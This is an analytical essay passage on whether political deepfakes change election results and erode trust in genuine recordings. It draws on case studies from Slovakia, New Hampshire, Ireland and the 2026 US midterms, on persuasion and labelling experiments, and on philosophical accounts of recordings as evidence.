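Likeness laws mainly protect the person a deepfake shows. In an election, voters also have grounds for complaint, and so might everyone else who has to live under the winner. There is no good evidence that a deepfake has ever changed who won an election, partly because the effect would be so hard to measure. But a deepfake can do wrong without changing the result.

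### Voters, candidates and the process

In *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes*, Diakopoulos and Johnson (2019) wrote eight imaginary scenarios about the 2020 US presidential election and asked who would suffer in each. They distinguished harm to the voters who see a deepfake, harm to the candidates and campaigns it shows, and threats to the integrity of the election.

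A deepfake can harm voters by intimidating them as well as by deceiving them, as the summary of the pair's talk *What Should Technical Experts Do About Deepfakes?* points out. Suppose a fake video shows a police chief announcing that officers will check immigration papers at polling stations. A citizen who lives with undocumented relatives might stay at home to protect them. She would then lose her vote, even though the video shows no candidate and doesn't change her opinion of any.

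Deepfakes can take up candidates' time as well as damage their reputations. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports the political scientist Travis Ridout's warning that candidates may spend more time fighting misinformation and less explaining what they would do in office. This is close to Rini and Cohen's illocutionary harm, but it also affects voters, who hear less about a candidate's plans when the candidate spends the last week of a campaign on denials.

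Voters and candidates can be wronged even if the result stays the same. If two rival campaigns each release a fake that persuades 5,000 people to vote for its side, the effects cancel out, but 10,000 people have voted on the basis of a lie. They seem to have much the same complaint as people whose ballots a dishonest clerk throws away in a landslide, who are wronged even though their votes would have made no difference.

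The harm-based account can explain this only if voters have an interest in more than the result. Plausibly, they also have an interest in voting for whoever they actually support. Otherwise, someone tricked out of voting in a landslide would have lost almost nothing, since their vote had almost no chance of deciding the election. The result still greatly affects how serious the wrong is, because a fake that puts the wrong person in office harms people who never saw it.

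### Why a deepfake might decide an election

The alarming scenario is a deepfake released the night before an election, which would still have nearly its full effect when people voted. Voters can't take back their choice if they learn the truth the next day, which makes an election the clearest example of what Chesney and Citron call a decisional chokepoint. A fake released a month earlier would be less dangerous, since the damage in the experiment with fakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma had largely faded within a week.

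Deepfakes are slow to correct. The police took three months to announce that the recording of the Maryland principal was fake, and a candidate may have only one day before the vote. Even a prompt correction may not be enough, since a fact-check did not repair Pelosi's or Buma's reputation.

Some elections are also very close. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters had chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have become president. A fake that reached 269,000 of Bush's supporters and persuaded one in a thousand to switch to Gore would have changed the result.

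Campaigns can also choose who sees a fake. In a 2019 article for Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the future of journalism, Diakopoulos and Johnson warned that the technology gives disinformation more speed, scale and "potential for personalization". A small Dutch experiment, published by Tom Dobber and colleagues in 2021, gives this some support. Some of the 278 participants saw a deepfake in which Buma seemed to joke about the crucifixion. It lowered their opinions of him but not, on average, of his Christian Democratic party. Religious participants who had supported the party did think less of it, but that subgroup was small, so the finding is fragile. A campaign that could find such people would not need to show the fake to anyone else, and if it spread only in private messages, the candidate might not hear of it until after the vote. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that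 the data AI companies gathered during the 2026 campaign will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences.

The worry is that one of the many elections held around the world each year will be close enough for a well-timed deepfake to decide it, even if deepfakes are not especially persuasive in general.

### Why most deepfakes probably don't

The best reason to doubt that deepfakes have changed elections is that even well-funded professionals find it very hard to change how people vote. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaigning in the United States. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. In 2020 Alexander Coppock and colleagues published 59 experiments in which about 34,000 people saw political advertisements from the 2016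 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish reliably from no effect.

Most voters have already chosen a party, and the people most likely to watch and share a humiliating fake of a candidate already dislike that candidate. A deepfake may therefore change very few votes even if a million people enjoy it.

Anyone who wants to deceive voters has simpler methods than deepfakes. Habgood-Coote's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* points out that people already edit videos misleadingly, present them out of context or change their speed. The Texas Tribune (2026) calls such material "cheapfakes" and treats AI as a faster and more accessible way to do what people were already doing. At the end of 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes that *WIRED* had collected from around the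 world. Half were not meant to deceive anyone. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the makers of the deceptive ones could have achieved much the same without AI.

This last argument shows only that banning deepfakes might not help much, because the forger would write a letter instead. Even if a deepfake is no better than a forged letter at deceiving voters, it can still decide an election, just as the letter could.

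The evidence on persuasion doesn't cover every kind of fake either. The experiments measured whether campaigning changes people's choice of candidate. But someone can also use a fake to stop loyal supporters, who are hard to persuade, from voting for their candidate, by claiming that the vote has moved to Thursday or that the candidate has withdrawn.

### Slovakia, 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak rules restrict campaigning and election coverage in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made the denials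 harder to publicise. Progressive Slovakia came second to Smer, whose leader, the former prime minister Robert Fico, returned to power.

The recording is unlikely to have swung this election, though commentators have called it the first election swung by a deepfake because it is so close to the alarming scenario. Smer won about 23 per cent of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 18 per cent, a gap of almost 148,000 votes. To decide who came first by switching voters from one party to the other, the recording would have had to switch about 74,000 of them, or roughly one in nine of Smer's voters. Coming first also didn't make Fico prime minister by itself, because he needed two other parties to form a government.

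Two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, which may have made the result look suspicious. But the recording can't explain the error in those polls, because exit polls ask people how they have just voted, and these voters had already had two days to hear the recording. If it had changed their votes, their answers would have reflected that.

Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik examined the case in 2024 and thought the attention to AI had distracted people from better explanations, including politicians who spread disinformation themselves and an electorate unusually open to pro-Russian claims. The recording may well have cost Šimečka some votes, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

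### New Hampshire, 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats answered phone calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice. The message told them to save their vote for the general election in November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting again. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's opponents, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer said he wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI.

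The call did not change who won. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received it. Biden was not on the ballot, but nearly 80,000 people wrote his name in, while his closest rival, Dean Phillips, had about 24,000 votes. Even if all 25,000 recipients had been Biden supporters and had stayed at home, he would still have won comfortably.

The call may still have stopped some people from voting, which would be a serious wrong to them even if it didn't change who won. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

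### Ireland and New York, 2025

In the last days of Ireland's presidential campaign in October 2025, a fake news bulletin circulated on Facebook. It imitated the national broadcaster, RTÉ, and showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. She complained to the authorities and told voters that she was still a candidate. A few days later she won with 63 per cent of first-preference votes. As in New Hampshire, the fake gave supporters a reason to stay at home rather than to change their minds about her. Her margin was far too large for the fake to have affected the outcome.

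In New York's mayoral election the following month, Andrew Cuomo's campaign openly used AI to make ads about Zohran Mamdani, who won. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* says the ads drew widespread criticism, and takes this as one sign that such advertising can backfire. But Mamdani had already beaten Cuomo in the Democratic primary that summer, so Cuomo was hardly the favourite even without the ads.

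### The American midterms of 2026

A year later, AI advertising had become routine. The journalism institute Poynter found that spending on promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms was more than 3,000 times higher than in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republican party ran about 90 per cent of the ads.

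The most detailed figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) lists 33 ads and about $20 million of spending in its May count, and 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. By 11 October the project had found 220 videos and more than $137 million, according to Rogelberg. More than 70 per cent of those videos carried no notice that they used AI. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this on a patchwork of state laws. No federal rule requires a notice, and courts have blocked some state rules.

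These totals cover more than deepfakes. The Wesleyan Media Project included any ad with visuals made or enhanced by AI, and some campaigns used the software only to replace stock footage with, for instance, a picture of a handshake. A handshake between two people who don't exist misleads nobody about anything important, so a missing label on it matters little. The 70 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the videos deceived people. The totals also understate AI use, since researchers can easily miss an ad that doesn't declare it.

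Realistic fakes of an opponent are at the other extreme. *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, 2026) gives the example of Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Georgia, who released a deepfake of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff in November 2025. Many ads fall somewhere between this and the handshake. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one, viewed millions of times, in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, wears a dress and sings about transgender children in a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. Presumably few viewers thought he had really recorded it, but it could still have misled people about his policies, as a cartoon could. Labelling an ad as AI-generated tells viewers that the performance is fake, but not whether the ad misrepresents the candidate.

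Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. An ad from his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed him writing in a Bible with a crayon while delivering a monologue about God and gender that he never gave. Talarico made the fakes an issue in his own ads. In one, described by Shuham (2026) in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, he walks among television sets playing the attack ads and says that he doesn't need AI, "because the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI".

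Talarico won by 12 points, according to *How Talarico beat Musk's millions in Texas* (Mesa, 2026). Republicans also lost heavily elsewhere, and Javaid (2026) concludes that *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. This is right in the sense that the ads did not win Texas for Paxton, but the result doesn't show how many votes they moved. They might have cut Talarico's margin from 14 points, or backfired and raised it from 10. The two sides together spent $560 million on that election, and Talarico's chief strategist credited the win to early advertising, work with Latino voters and an effort to seem "normal".

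The same campaign also showed that a falsehood needs little technology. When Talarico had the flu and missed nearly two weeks of public events, Paxton's campaign encouraged a rumour that he was in a psychiatric hospital in Ohio. Mesa reports that the rumour collapsed within hours, after the hospital announced that it had never treated him. He was lucky that the rumour named a hospital, which could contradict it as an independent witness. A candidate shown in a deepfake talking privately in a car may have no such witness.

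Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI, so the weak results of 2026 may not last. But voters are learning too. Some of the campaign operatives whom Axios interviewed thought that most people could already tell what was real, and would punish a candidate who tried to fool them. Given how badly people do in detection tests, the operatives are too optimistic about voters' ability to spot fakes. It is easier to believe that voters would punish a candidate if they found out about the deception.

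### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can separate the effect of a fake from everything else that influences an election. The most useful one for comparing deepfakes with older methods is by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025. They showed a representative sample of Americans an imitation news feed containing an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, randomly assigning people to see it as a deepfake video, hear it as audio or read it as text. This experiment and a second one on detection had 5,750 participants in total. Up to about half of those who saw a fake video believed it, but audio and text were about as convincing, and the video did no more damage than they did to people's feelings about Warren.

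That result supports the sceptics because it shows that video adds little to a lie, at least when people see it in a news feed. But it also undermines them, because a great many people believed the lie in every form. Even so, believing a scandal doesn't necessarily change someone's vote. A voter might believe that Warren behaved badly and still vote for her because she is a Democrat.

The experiment on Pelosi and Buma found the opposite. Participants mostly didn't believe the deepfakes, but they still thought measurably less of the politicians. One possible explanation is that the experiment measured opinions right after people had watched the politicians appear to say something offensive, when the impression was freshest. None of the experiments on political deepfakes described here measured real votes. Researchers can't ethically release a convincing fake of a candidate during a campaign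 to see what happens.

### Experiments on labels

A label might make people disbelieve a deepfake or make campaigns reluctant to use one. The evidence for the first effect is mixed. Warnings often failed in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, and research on AI-generated text also suggests that labels have less effect than their supporters hope. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate, whether or not it was true, but this effect was a third as large as the effect of labelling it false.

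In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly everyone believed them. The result is limited evidence about deepfakes because the messages made arguments, and an argument is just as good if a machine wrote it. A deepfake is supposed to be evidence that something happened, so an accurate label gives viewers a reason to disregard it.

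The most relevant study of campaign ads is a 2024 experiment by Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University, with about 1,000 participants and invented candidates. When an attack ad carried a notice about AI, people thought less of the candidate who had made the ad. The notice did little to help the candidate under attack. If real voters react similarly, labels could deter campaigns from using deepfakes, but they also give campaigns a strong reason not to label ads unless the law requires it. Voters would think less of a candidate for disclosing an artificial handshake, but a candidate who hid an artificial confession would avoid that penalty. This may partly explain why so few of the midterm ads had a label. A label saying which part of an ad is artificial would be fairer than a general notice about AI.

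### How many votes a fake would have to move

Suppose that one million people vote in an election and that, without any deepfake, candidate A would beat candidate B by 505,000 votes to 495,000. Someone then releases a deepfake of A. Each person who switches from A to B reduces A's 10,000-vote lead by two, because A loses one vote and B gains one. The deepfake must therefore persuade 5,000 people to switch to produce a tie, and 5,001 for B to win.

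If 200,000 voters see the fake, it must make 5,000 of them, or 2.5 per cent, switch from A to B. This assumes that it has no effect on anyone else and drives nobody towards A. But only people who were going to vote for A can switch away from A, and a fake attacking A will probably circulate mostly among people who prefer B. If 80,000 of the viewers supported A, the fake has to win over 6.25 per cent of them. If it makes them stay at home instead, each lost supporter reduces the lead by one vote rather than two, so it has to affect twice as many.

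| Effect on A's supporters | People needed for a tie | Share of all 200,000 viewers | Share of the 80,000 who supported A |
|---|---|---|---|
| They switch to B | 5,000 | 2.5% | 6.25% |
| They stay at home | 10,000 | 5% | 12.5% |

Now suppose the fake is about as effective as the average advertisement in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, and changes the votes of 0.7 per cent of those who see it. Those 1,400 switched votes reduce A's lead by 2,800, so A still wins by 7,200. A would win even if the fake were three times as effective. But if A's original lead had been 2,000 votes, a fake with the average effect would have changed the result.

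Reach matters as much as persuasiveness. If all one million voters saw the ordinary fake, it would switch 7,000 votes and B would win. This is one reason to worry more about fakes repeated by television stations or shared by a candidate with a large following than about those that stay in the small online communities where they began.

### What would count as proof

A fake could not have decided an election if it reached fewer voters than it needed to sway to change the result, as in New Hampshire. This is the easiest thing to establish about a fake's effect, and platforms could make the test possible much more often by publishing how many people in the constituency saw a fake before the polls closed. Worldwide view counts are of little use because they include foreigners, children and repeat views.

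If a fake did reach enough people, researchers would have to estimate how many votes it changed. Asking voters is unreliable because people are poor judges of why they voted as they did, and supporters of a defeated candidate have a reason to blame a fake. Comparing people who saw it with people who didn't is also unreliable, because those who saw it may already have been hostile to the candidate.

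A better study would interview the same voters before and after the fake appeared to see whose intentions changed. Even then, the effect would be small compared with the usual errors of a survey. In the invented election, the study would need to show whether the fake moved at least 2.5 per cent of its viewers. A simple comparison of 3,200 people who saw it with 3,200 who didn't has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, as large as the effect itself. Reducing the margin to half a point would take nearly 77,000 people in each group. Interviewing the same people repeatedly reduces the numbers needed, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 voters would still be too small. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* calls the effect on the 2024 presidential election difficult to quantify, and the size of survey errors is much of the reason.

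Accidents sometimes provide a better comparison. If a platform removes a fake six hours earlier in one region than in another, or a robocaller picks numbers at random from a list of party members, the people who saw or heard the fake should resemble those who didn't. Fakes that tell people not to vote are the easiest to study this way, at least in the United States, where official records show who voted but not for whom. With the robocaller's phone records, researchers could check whether the people he called voted at a lower rate than others on the list.

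To show convincingly that a deepfake changed an election result, researchers would need a reliable count of the voters who saw it, a fair comparison group, and an estimate of votes lost whose low end still exceeds the winning margin. They would also have to subtract any votes the candidate gained from sympathy or anger. In a multi-party system like Slovakia's, they would then have to work out which parties would have formed a government. None of the elections described here has evidence that comes close to this standard. A study of votes would also miss any effect on who stands for election, for example if sexual deepfakes put women off becoming candidates.

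Even if a deepfake were proven to have changed an election's result, it would be only one of many causes. If a candidate won by 537 votes, a fake that switched 300 votes from the loser to the winner would have decided the election, but so would a badly designed ballot paper or a rainstorm that had the same effect. The fake's maker would deserve blame for what he did, but he would not be the main reason so many people voted as they did.

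Claiming without this sort of evidence that a deepfake stole an election can also do harm. If the fake did not change the result, the claim gives millions of people a false reason to reject a government they fairly elected. Such claims are especially tempting when the better candidate lost.

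## Whether deepfakes destroy trust in real recordings

Deepfakes can mislead people who never see one. Someone who knows how easily software fabricates a video may reject a genuine one, and a guilty person can exploit that doubt. Some philosophers fear that all recordings will stop working as evidence. There is little sign of this so far, but some evidence suggests that people are beginning to doubt genuine recordings.

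### Recordings as a check on what people say

Most of what people know about public events comes from what others tell them. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings are an "epistemic backstop" that helps keep this testimony honest, because a recording may expose anyone who lies.

A recording sometimes settles a particular dispute, an effect Rini calls acute correction. President Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. In 1974 he handed over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks.

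Rini thinks a less visible effect, passive regulation, matters more. People are more careful about what they say about an event when they know someone may have recorded it. In 2017 Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, then admitted he had none. Many observers found Comey more believable as a result. Comey knew about Nixon's tapes, so he had a strong reason not to say anything a recording could contradict.

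Deepfakes threaten both effects. Rini imagines a politician who says something offensive during a video call with a television programme. Her staff insist the caller was an actor using software to imitate her. Experts argue for days about lip movements and blinks, and most viewers believe whichever side they already supported. Rini calls this a backstop crisis. Even if people decide the call was genuine, they have learned somebody can plausibly challenge any recording. After enough of these crises, people would have less reason to tell the truth about public events, because they could dismiss any recording that contradicted them.

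Rini's argument relies on a difference between photographs and paintings. In Berlin, she saw a painting of a temple in Sicily that seemed wrong, because she had visited the ruins. A photograph confirmed that the painter had used an impossible viewpoint. Believing a painting is like believing a witness, since it shows what the painter chose to show. A camera records whatever is in front of it, including things the photographer never noticed. If people start to treat recordings like paintings, a recording will count only as more testimony and can't settle a disagreement between witnesses.

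### How much a recording tells us

The philosopher Don Fallis made a related argument in 2020. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) explains his measure of how much information a video carries. A video carries information that an event happened only if it is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it did not. The larger the ratio of the first probability to the second, the more information the video carries.

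Fallis compares videos to a coral snake's stripes, which warn predators that the snake is venomous. If harmless snakes with similar stripes become more common, predators learn less from the stripes, even though coral snakes have not changed.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that rumours accuse 1,000 politicians of taking bribes, and that 100 of them did. Before we see any video, each has a 10 per cent chance of being guilty. A video of the bribe appears for 60 per cent of the guilty politicians, and a fake appears for 1 per cent of the innocent ones. That makes 60 genuine videos and 9 fakes. If we see one of these videos, the chance that the politician in it took a bribe is 60 out of 69, or about 87 per cent.

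Now suppose that better software raises the share of innocent politicians who appear in a fake from 1 to 20 per cent. There are still 60 genuine videos, but there are now 180 fakes:

- with few fakes, (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.87
- with many fakes, (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

The ratio has fallen from 60 to 3. The genuine videos are as accurate as before, but someone who cannot tell them from the fakes should now think a politician shown taking a bribe is probably innocent. The video is still evidence of guilt, because it raises the chance of guilt from 10 to 25 per cent. It would provide no evidence only if innocent politicians were as likely to appear in fakes as guilty ones were to appear in genuine videos.

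A second, independent video would raise the chance from 25 to 50 per cent, but someone who can fake one video can often fake another. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that no camera had captured the incident, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. Rini points out that the videos were convincing partly because nobody thought a forger could produce them so quickly.

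Fakes may also prevent people from knowing things that they correctly believe. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, Matthews and Kidd imagine a doctor who examines a genuine scan and rightly concludes that the patient has no tumour, unaware that a hacker has added fake tumours to all the other scans in the batch. They doubt that the doctor knows the patient is healthy, because she could easily have picked up a fake. Their doubt seems plausible when fakes surround the genuine scan, but less so when a fake is merely possible, since people have always been able to forge letters and we still learn things from them.

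### Trust in the people behind the camera

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote doubts that recordings ever worked as Rini describes. When you read a thermometer, you rely on the people who designed, made and maintained it. When you look at a press photograph, you rely on photographers and editors who follow rules and punish cheats. On this view, recordings have always depended on human honesty, and deepfakes make them less reliable, as misleading edits already did, without turning them into a different sort of evidence.

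Fears like Rini's are also old. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits that seemed to include ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph any more. Two years later Eugène Appert illustrated the crimes of the Paris Commune by photographing actors and replacing their heads with those of the Commune's supporters. Film-makers faked naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898 with toy boats. This ended without any new device, as press photographers gradually came to see themselves as professionals committed to the facts and used "faker" as an insult for those who were not. Habgood-Coote suggests that people could make "deepfake" a term of criticism in the same way.

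The invented example shows how much good rules could help. Suppose that a newspaper receives all 240 videos and publishes 90 per cent of the genuine ones but only 2 per cent of the fakes. It publishes 54 genuine videos and about 4 fakes, so a reader can be about 94 per cent confident in any of them, compared with 87 per cent for an unchecked video when fakes were rare. But if the newspaper lets through 30 per cent of the fakes, it publishes 54 of each, and any video it publishes is as likely to be fake as genuine.

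So the dispute depends largely on how well people can check recordings. Automatic detectors did little better than chance on mobile phone videos in the tests by Postiglione and colleagues, so newspapers can't rely on them. Journalists can still ask who filmed the video, look for other witnesses and compare the background with the place where the event supposedly happened. These methods take time, and nobody applies them to most of what people watch on their phones.

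Rini could accept that trust always depended on social rules and reply that the rules worked because convincing video was hard to fake. She discusses old forgeries herself, including photographs from which Stalin's staff removed his former comrades. But people who doubted a photograph could ask to see a video. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), she doubted that anything could replace video in this role, though the article suggested that 3D video might do so for a while.

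She also worries that people may become too gullible or too suspicious before they learn to manage without recordings, since nobody alive remembers a world without them. Habgood-Coote's history gives this some support. Nearly 60 years after Mumler's trial, a New York tabloid was still printing composite pictures of scandals. If rules for deepfakes took as long to develop, most people now alive would not see them working.

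### Why cheating does not always ruin a signal

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in recordings, but deny that this is a serious threat. They compare photographs with animal signals, which often remain useful despite a good deal of cheating. Cheating stays limited if the sender and receiver both benefit from honesty, if physical limits make a signal hard to fake, if faking takes more effort or resources than honesty, or if others punish cheats. They find all four safeguards in photography. For example, most people who share family pictures want them to be accurate, cameras work largely automatically, and newspapers dismiss photographers who fake pictures.

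In 2022 they wrote that a convincing deepfake required powerful hardware, considerable skill and plenty of good footage. That argument is weaker now that nudification takes one photograph and a few minutes. They conceded that photographs could lose their value if dishonest pictures became as easy to make as honest ones, and some kinds of dishonest picture nearly are.

Shared interests don't help much in the cases that worry Rini either, because recordings are most valuable as a backstop when somebody has a reason to lie. A grandmother and the parents who send her pictures of a baby both want the pictures to be accurate, but Nixon did not share his investigators' interest in an accurate tape.

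Atencia-Linares and Artiga also argue that trusting videos can make sense even if most are fake. An insect may benefit from continuing to visit flowers when most are imitations without pollen, if a wasted visit does it little harm. In the bribery example, where a video has a 25 per cent chance of being genuine, believing it is worthwhile on average if the benefit of being right is more than three times the harm of being wrong. If most fakes showed cats doing funny things, being wrong would do almost no harm.

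However, the comparison leaves out the person in the video. The insect is harmed by its own mistakes, but a viewer who wrongly believes that a politician took a bribe may lose nothing while the politician loses his career. Viewers could therefore keep trusting videos long after that trust had begun to do more harm than good.

Deceptive fakes depend on the trust they exploit, so there would be little point in making them if nobody believed videos. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Deepfakes*, notes that several philosophers think deepfakes may cause their own demise for this reason. This makes a complete collapse of trust less likely, but the number of fakes could still settle at a level that leaves recordings much less useful than before. The argument also applies only to fakes that need to deceive someone, and many people who make sexual deepfakes don't mind if viewers know they are fake.

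### Whether less trust would be a good thing

Crippen, in *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, is more willing to see trust decline. He thinks deepfakes do so much damage because people presume that anything resembling a photograph shows something that happened. The harm should lessen as this presumption weakens. When Crippen was at school, classmates wrote in a home-made newspaper that he was involved in prostitution, which hurt him only a little because nobody believed it.

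More suspicion of video would have been useful even before deepfakes. During the Gulf War of 1991, American officials and commentators showed genuine footage of explosions and wrongly said it was of Patriot missiles destroying Iraqi Scuds. Crippen expects people to treat videos with the caution they once applied to written and spoken reports. They might still trust a few kinds, such as airport security footage and pictures from respected news organisations.

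This would be little comfort to Rini, who fears the loss of that presumption. The loss would also affect some people more than others. Rini notes that phone videos of police violence have helped black Americans to confront a public that did not believe them. In 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident, but a teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on his neck. She did not have the reputation of a respected news organisation, and without a recording it would have been her word and other bystanders' against a police statement.

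Crippen may also overestimate how much disbelief limits the harm. The fakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma damaged their reputations even though most participants in the experiment did not find the fakes credible.

### The liar's dividend

Guilty people tried to claim the liar's dividend by disputing genuine recordings even before convincing deepfakes were common. In 2018 a Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because he heard his own voice only through his body. Few people believed him, and he soon resigned, but today he could claim that AI had generated the recording.

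Officials now readily dismiss real recordings as fake. In September 2025 reporters asked Trump about a video of someone throwing things out of an upstairs window at the White House. Trump said it was probably AI, although his press office had already indicated that the video was genuine and showed a contractor doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. The same week, Venezuela's communications minister suggested that AI had generated a video of an American strike on a boat, although the United States had itself announced the strike.

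People who have nothing to hide can also wrongly call a recording fake, and this can be at least as dangerous as a guilty person's denial. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents thought that he was dead and that the army had faked the video. It was probably genuine, according to Rini, but the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

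Fallis's measure applies to denials as well as videos. Suppose 90 per cent of innocent people shown in an incriminating video say it is a deepfake, but only 10 per cent of guilty people do. A denial is then nine times as likely from an innocent person, so it is good evidence of innocence. If 90 per cent of guilty people say so too, a denial is no evidence either way. The liar's dividend should therefore shrink as more liars claim it, but so does the value of an honest denial. The Maryland school principal whose voice appeared in a fake racist recording would then have found it even harder to persuade anyone.

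### Experiments on false denials

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about or watched real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician made this claim. One version stressed that it is hard to know what is true, and another urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. The researchers compared these responses with a plain denial, an apology and silence, according to EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*.

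The false claims worked when people had read about the scandal. In one experiment described in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes this election*, 44 per cent of those who read about it said they would not support the politician. This fell to 32 to 34 per cent among those who also saw the politician call the story misinformation. Even people from the opposing party were susceptible. Lying won more support than apologising or staying silent, according to Cambridge University Press, although a fact-check eliminated the gain in another experiment.

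The claims usually failed when people had watched the scandal on video. This is good evidence against the view that deepfakes had already destroyed trust in recordings. Participants treated video much as Rini says people traditionally have, as something a politician cannot simply deny. But the paper first appeared online in 2024, before the video generators of 2025 and 2026, and viewers may since have become more willing to accept such an excuse.

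In two online experiments, warning voters about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real videos as well as manipulated ones, but no better at telling the two apart. If this happens outside experiments, some public education campaigns could be adding to the liar's dividend.

### Trust in news

An early study suggested that deepfakes cause more uncertainty than deception. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain different versions of BuzzFeed's fake video of Barack Obama, in which he appears to insult Trump. Some versions left out the part that reveals the video is fake. About one participant in six believed Obama had made the insult, and about a third were unsure. Unsure participants also trusted news on social media less. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to feel unsure, so something else may explain part of the link.

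Newer studies suggest that distrust of news in general does not always lead people to reject particular stories or sources. In 2024 Sacha Altay and colleagues published experiments with 2,735 Americans in which the share of false headlines ranged from 17 to 83 per cent. Seeing more false headlines reduced people's trust in news, but did not change how accurate they thought individual headlines were. The experiments used written headlines, so videos might have a different effect.

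In 2025 Filipe Campante and colleagues reported an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Trying to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones made readers trust news less, including news from that paper. Yet they visited its website slightly more over the next few days and were more likely to still be subscribers five months later. This supports Habgood-Coote's view, because the readers responded to doubt about pictures by relying more on an institution that checks them. But they already subscribed to a serious newspaper, and people who don't might give up on news.

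Surveys show no sudden collapse in trust either. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 40 per cent of people said they trusted most news most of the time, the same as in the previous two years. But that question is about news organisations, and someone could trust a newspaper as much as ever while doubting every video a stranger posts.

### Deepfakes as evidence in court

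Courts have more time than viewers to examine a recording, and can punish people who lie about one. In most American courts, someone who offers a video as evidence only has to show that a reasonable jury could find it genuine. Testimony from a witness that the video accurately shows what she saw is often enough. The jury then decides how much to believe.

In September 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski of Alameda County, California, dismissed the whole of a housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake. The video seemed to show a witness giving evidence, but she noticed that the voice was flat and disjointed, the face was blurred and the expressions kept repeating. In November she refused to reconsider the dismissal.

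Atencia-Linares and Artiga think this sort of punishment keeps signals honest. But it worked in this case because the fake was crude. Nobody can count the fakes that judges missed, so publicized cases may make courts look better at detecting fakes than they are.

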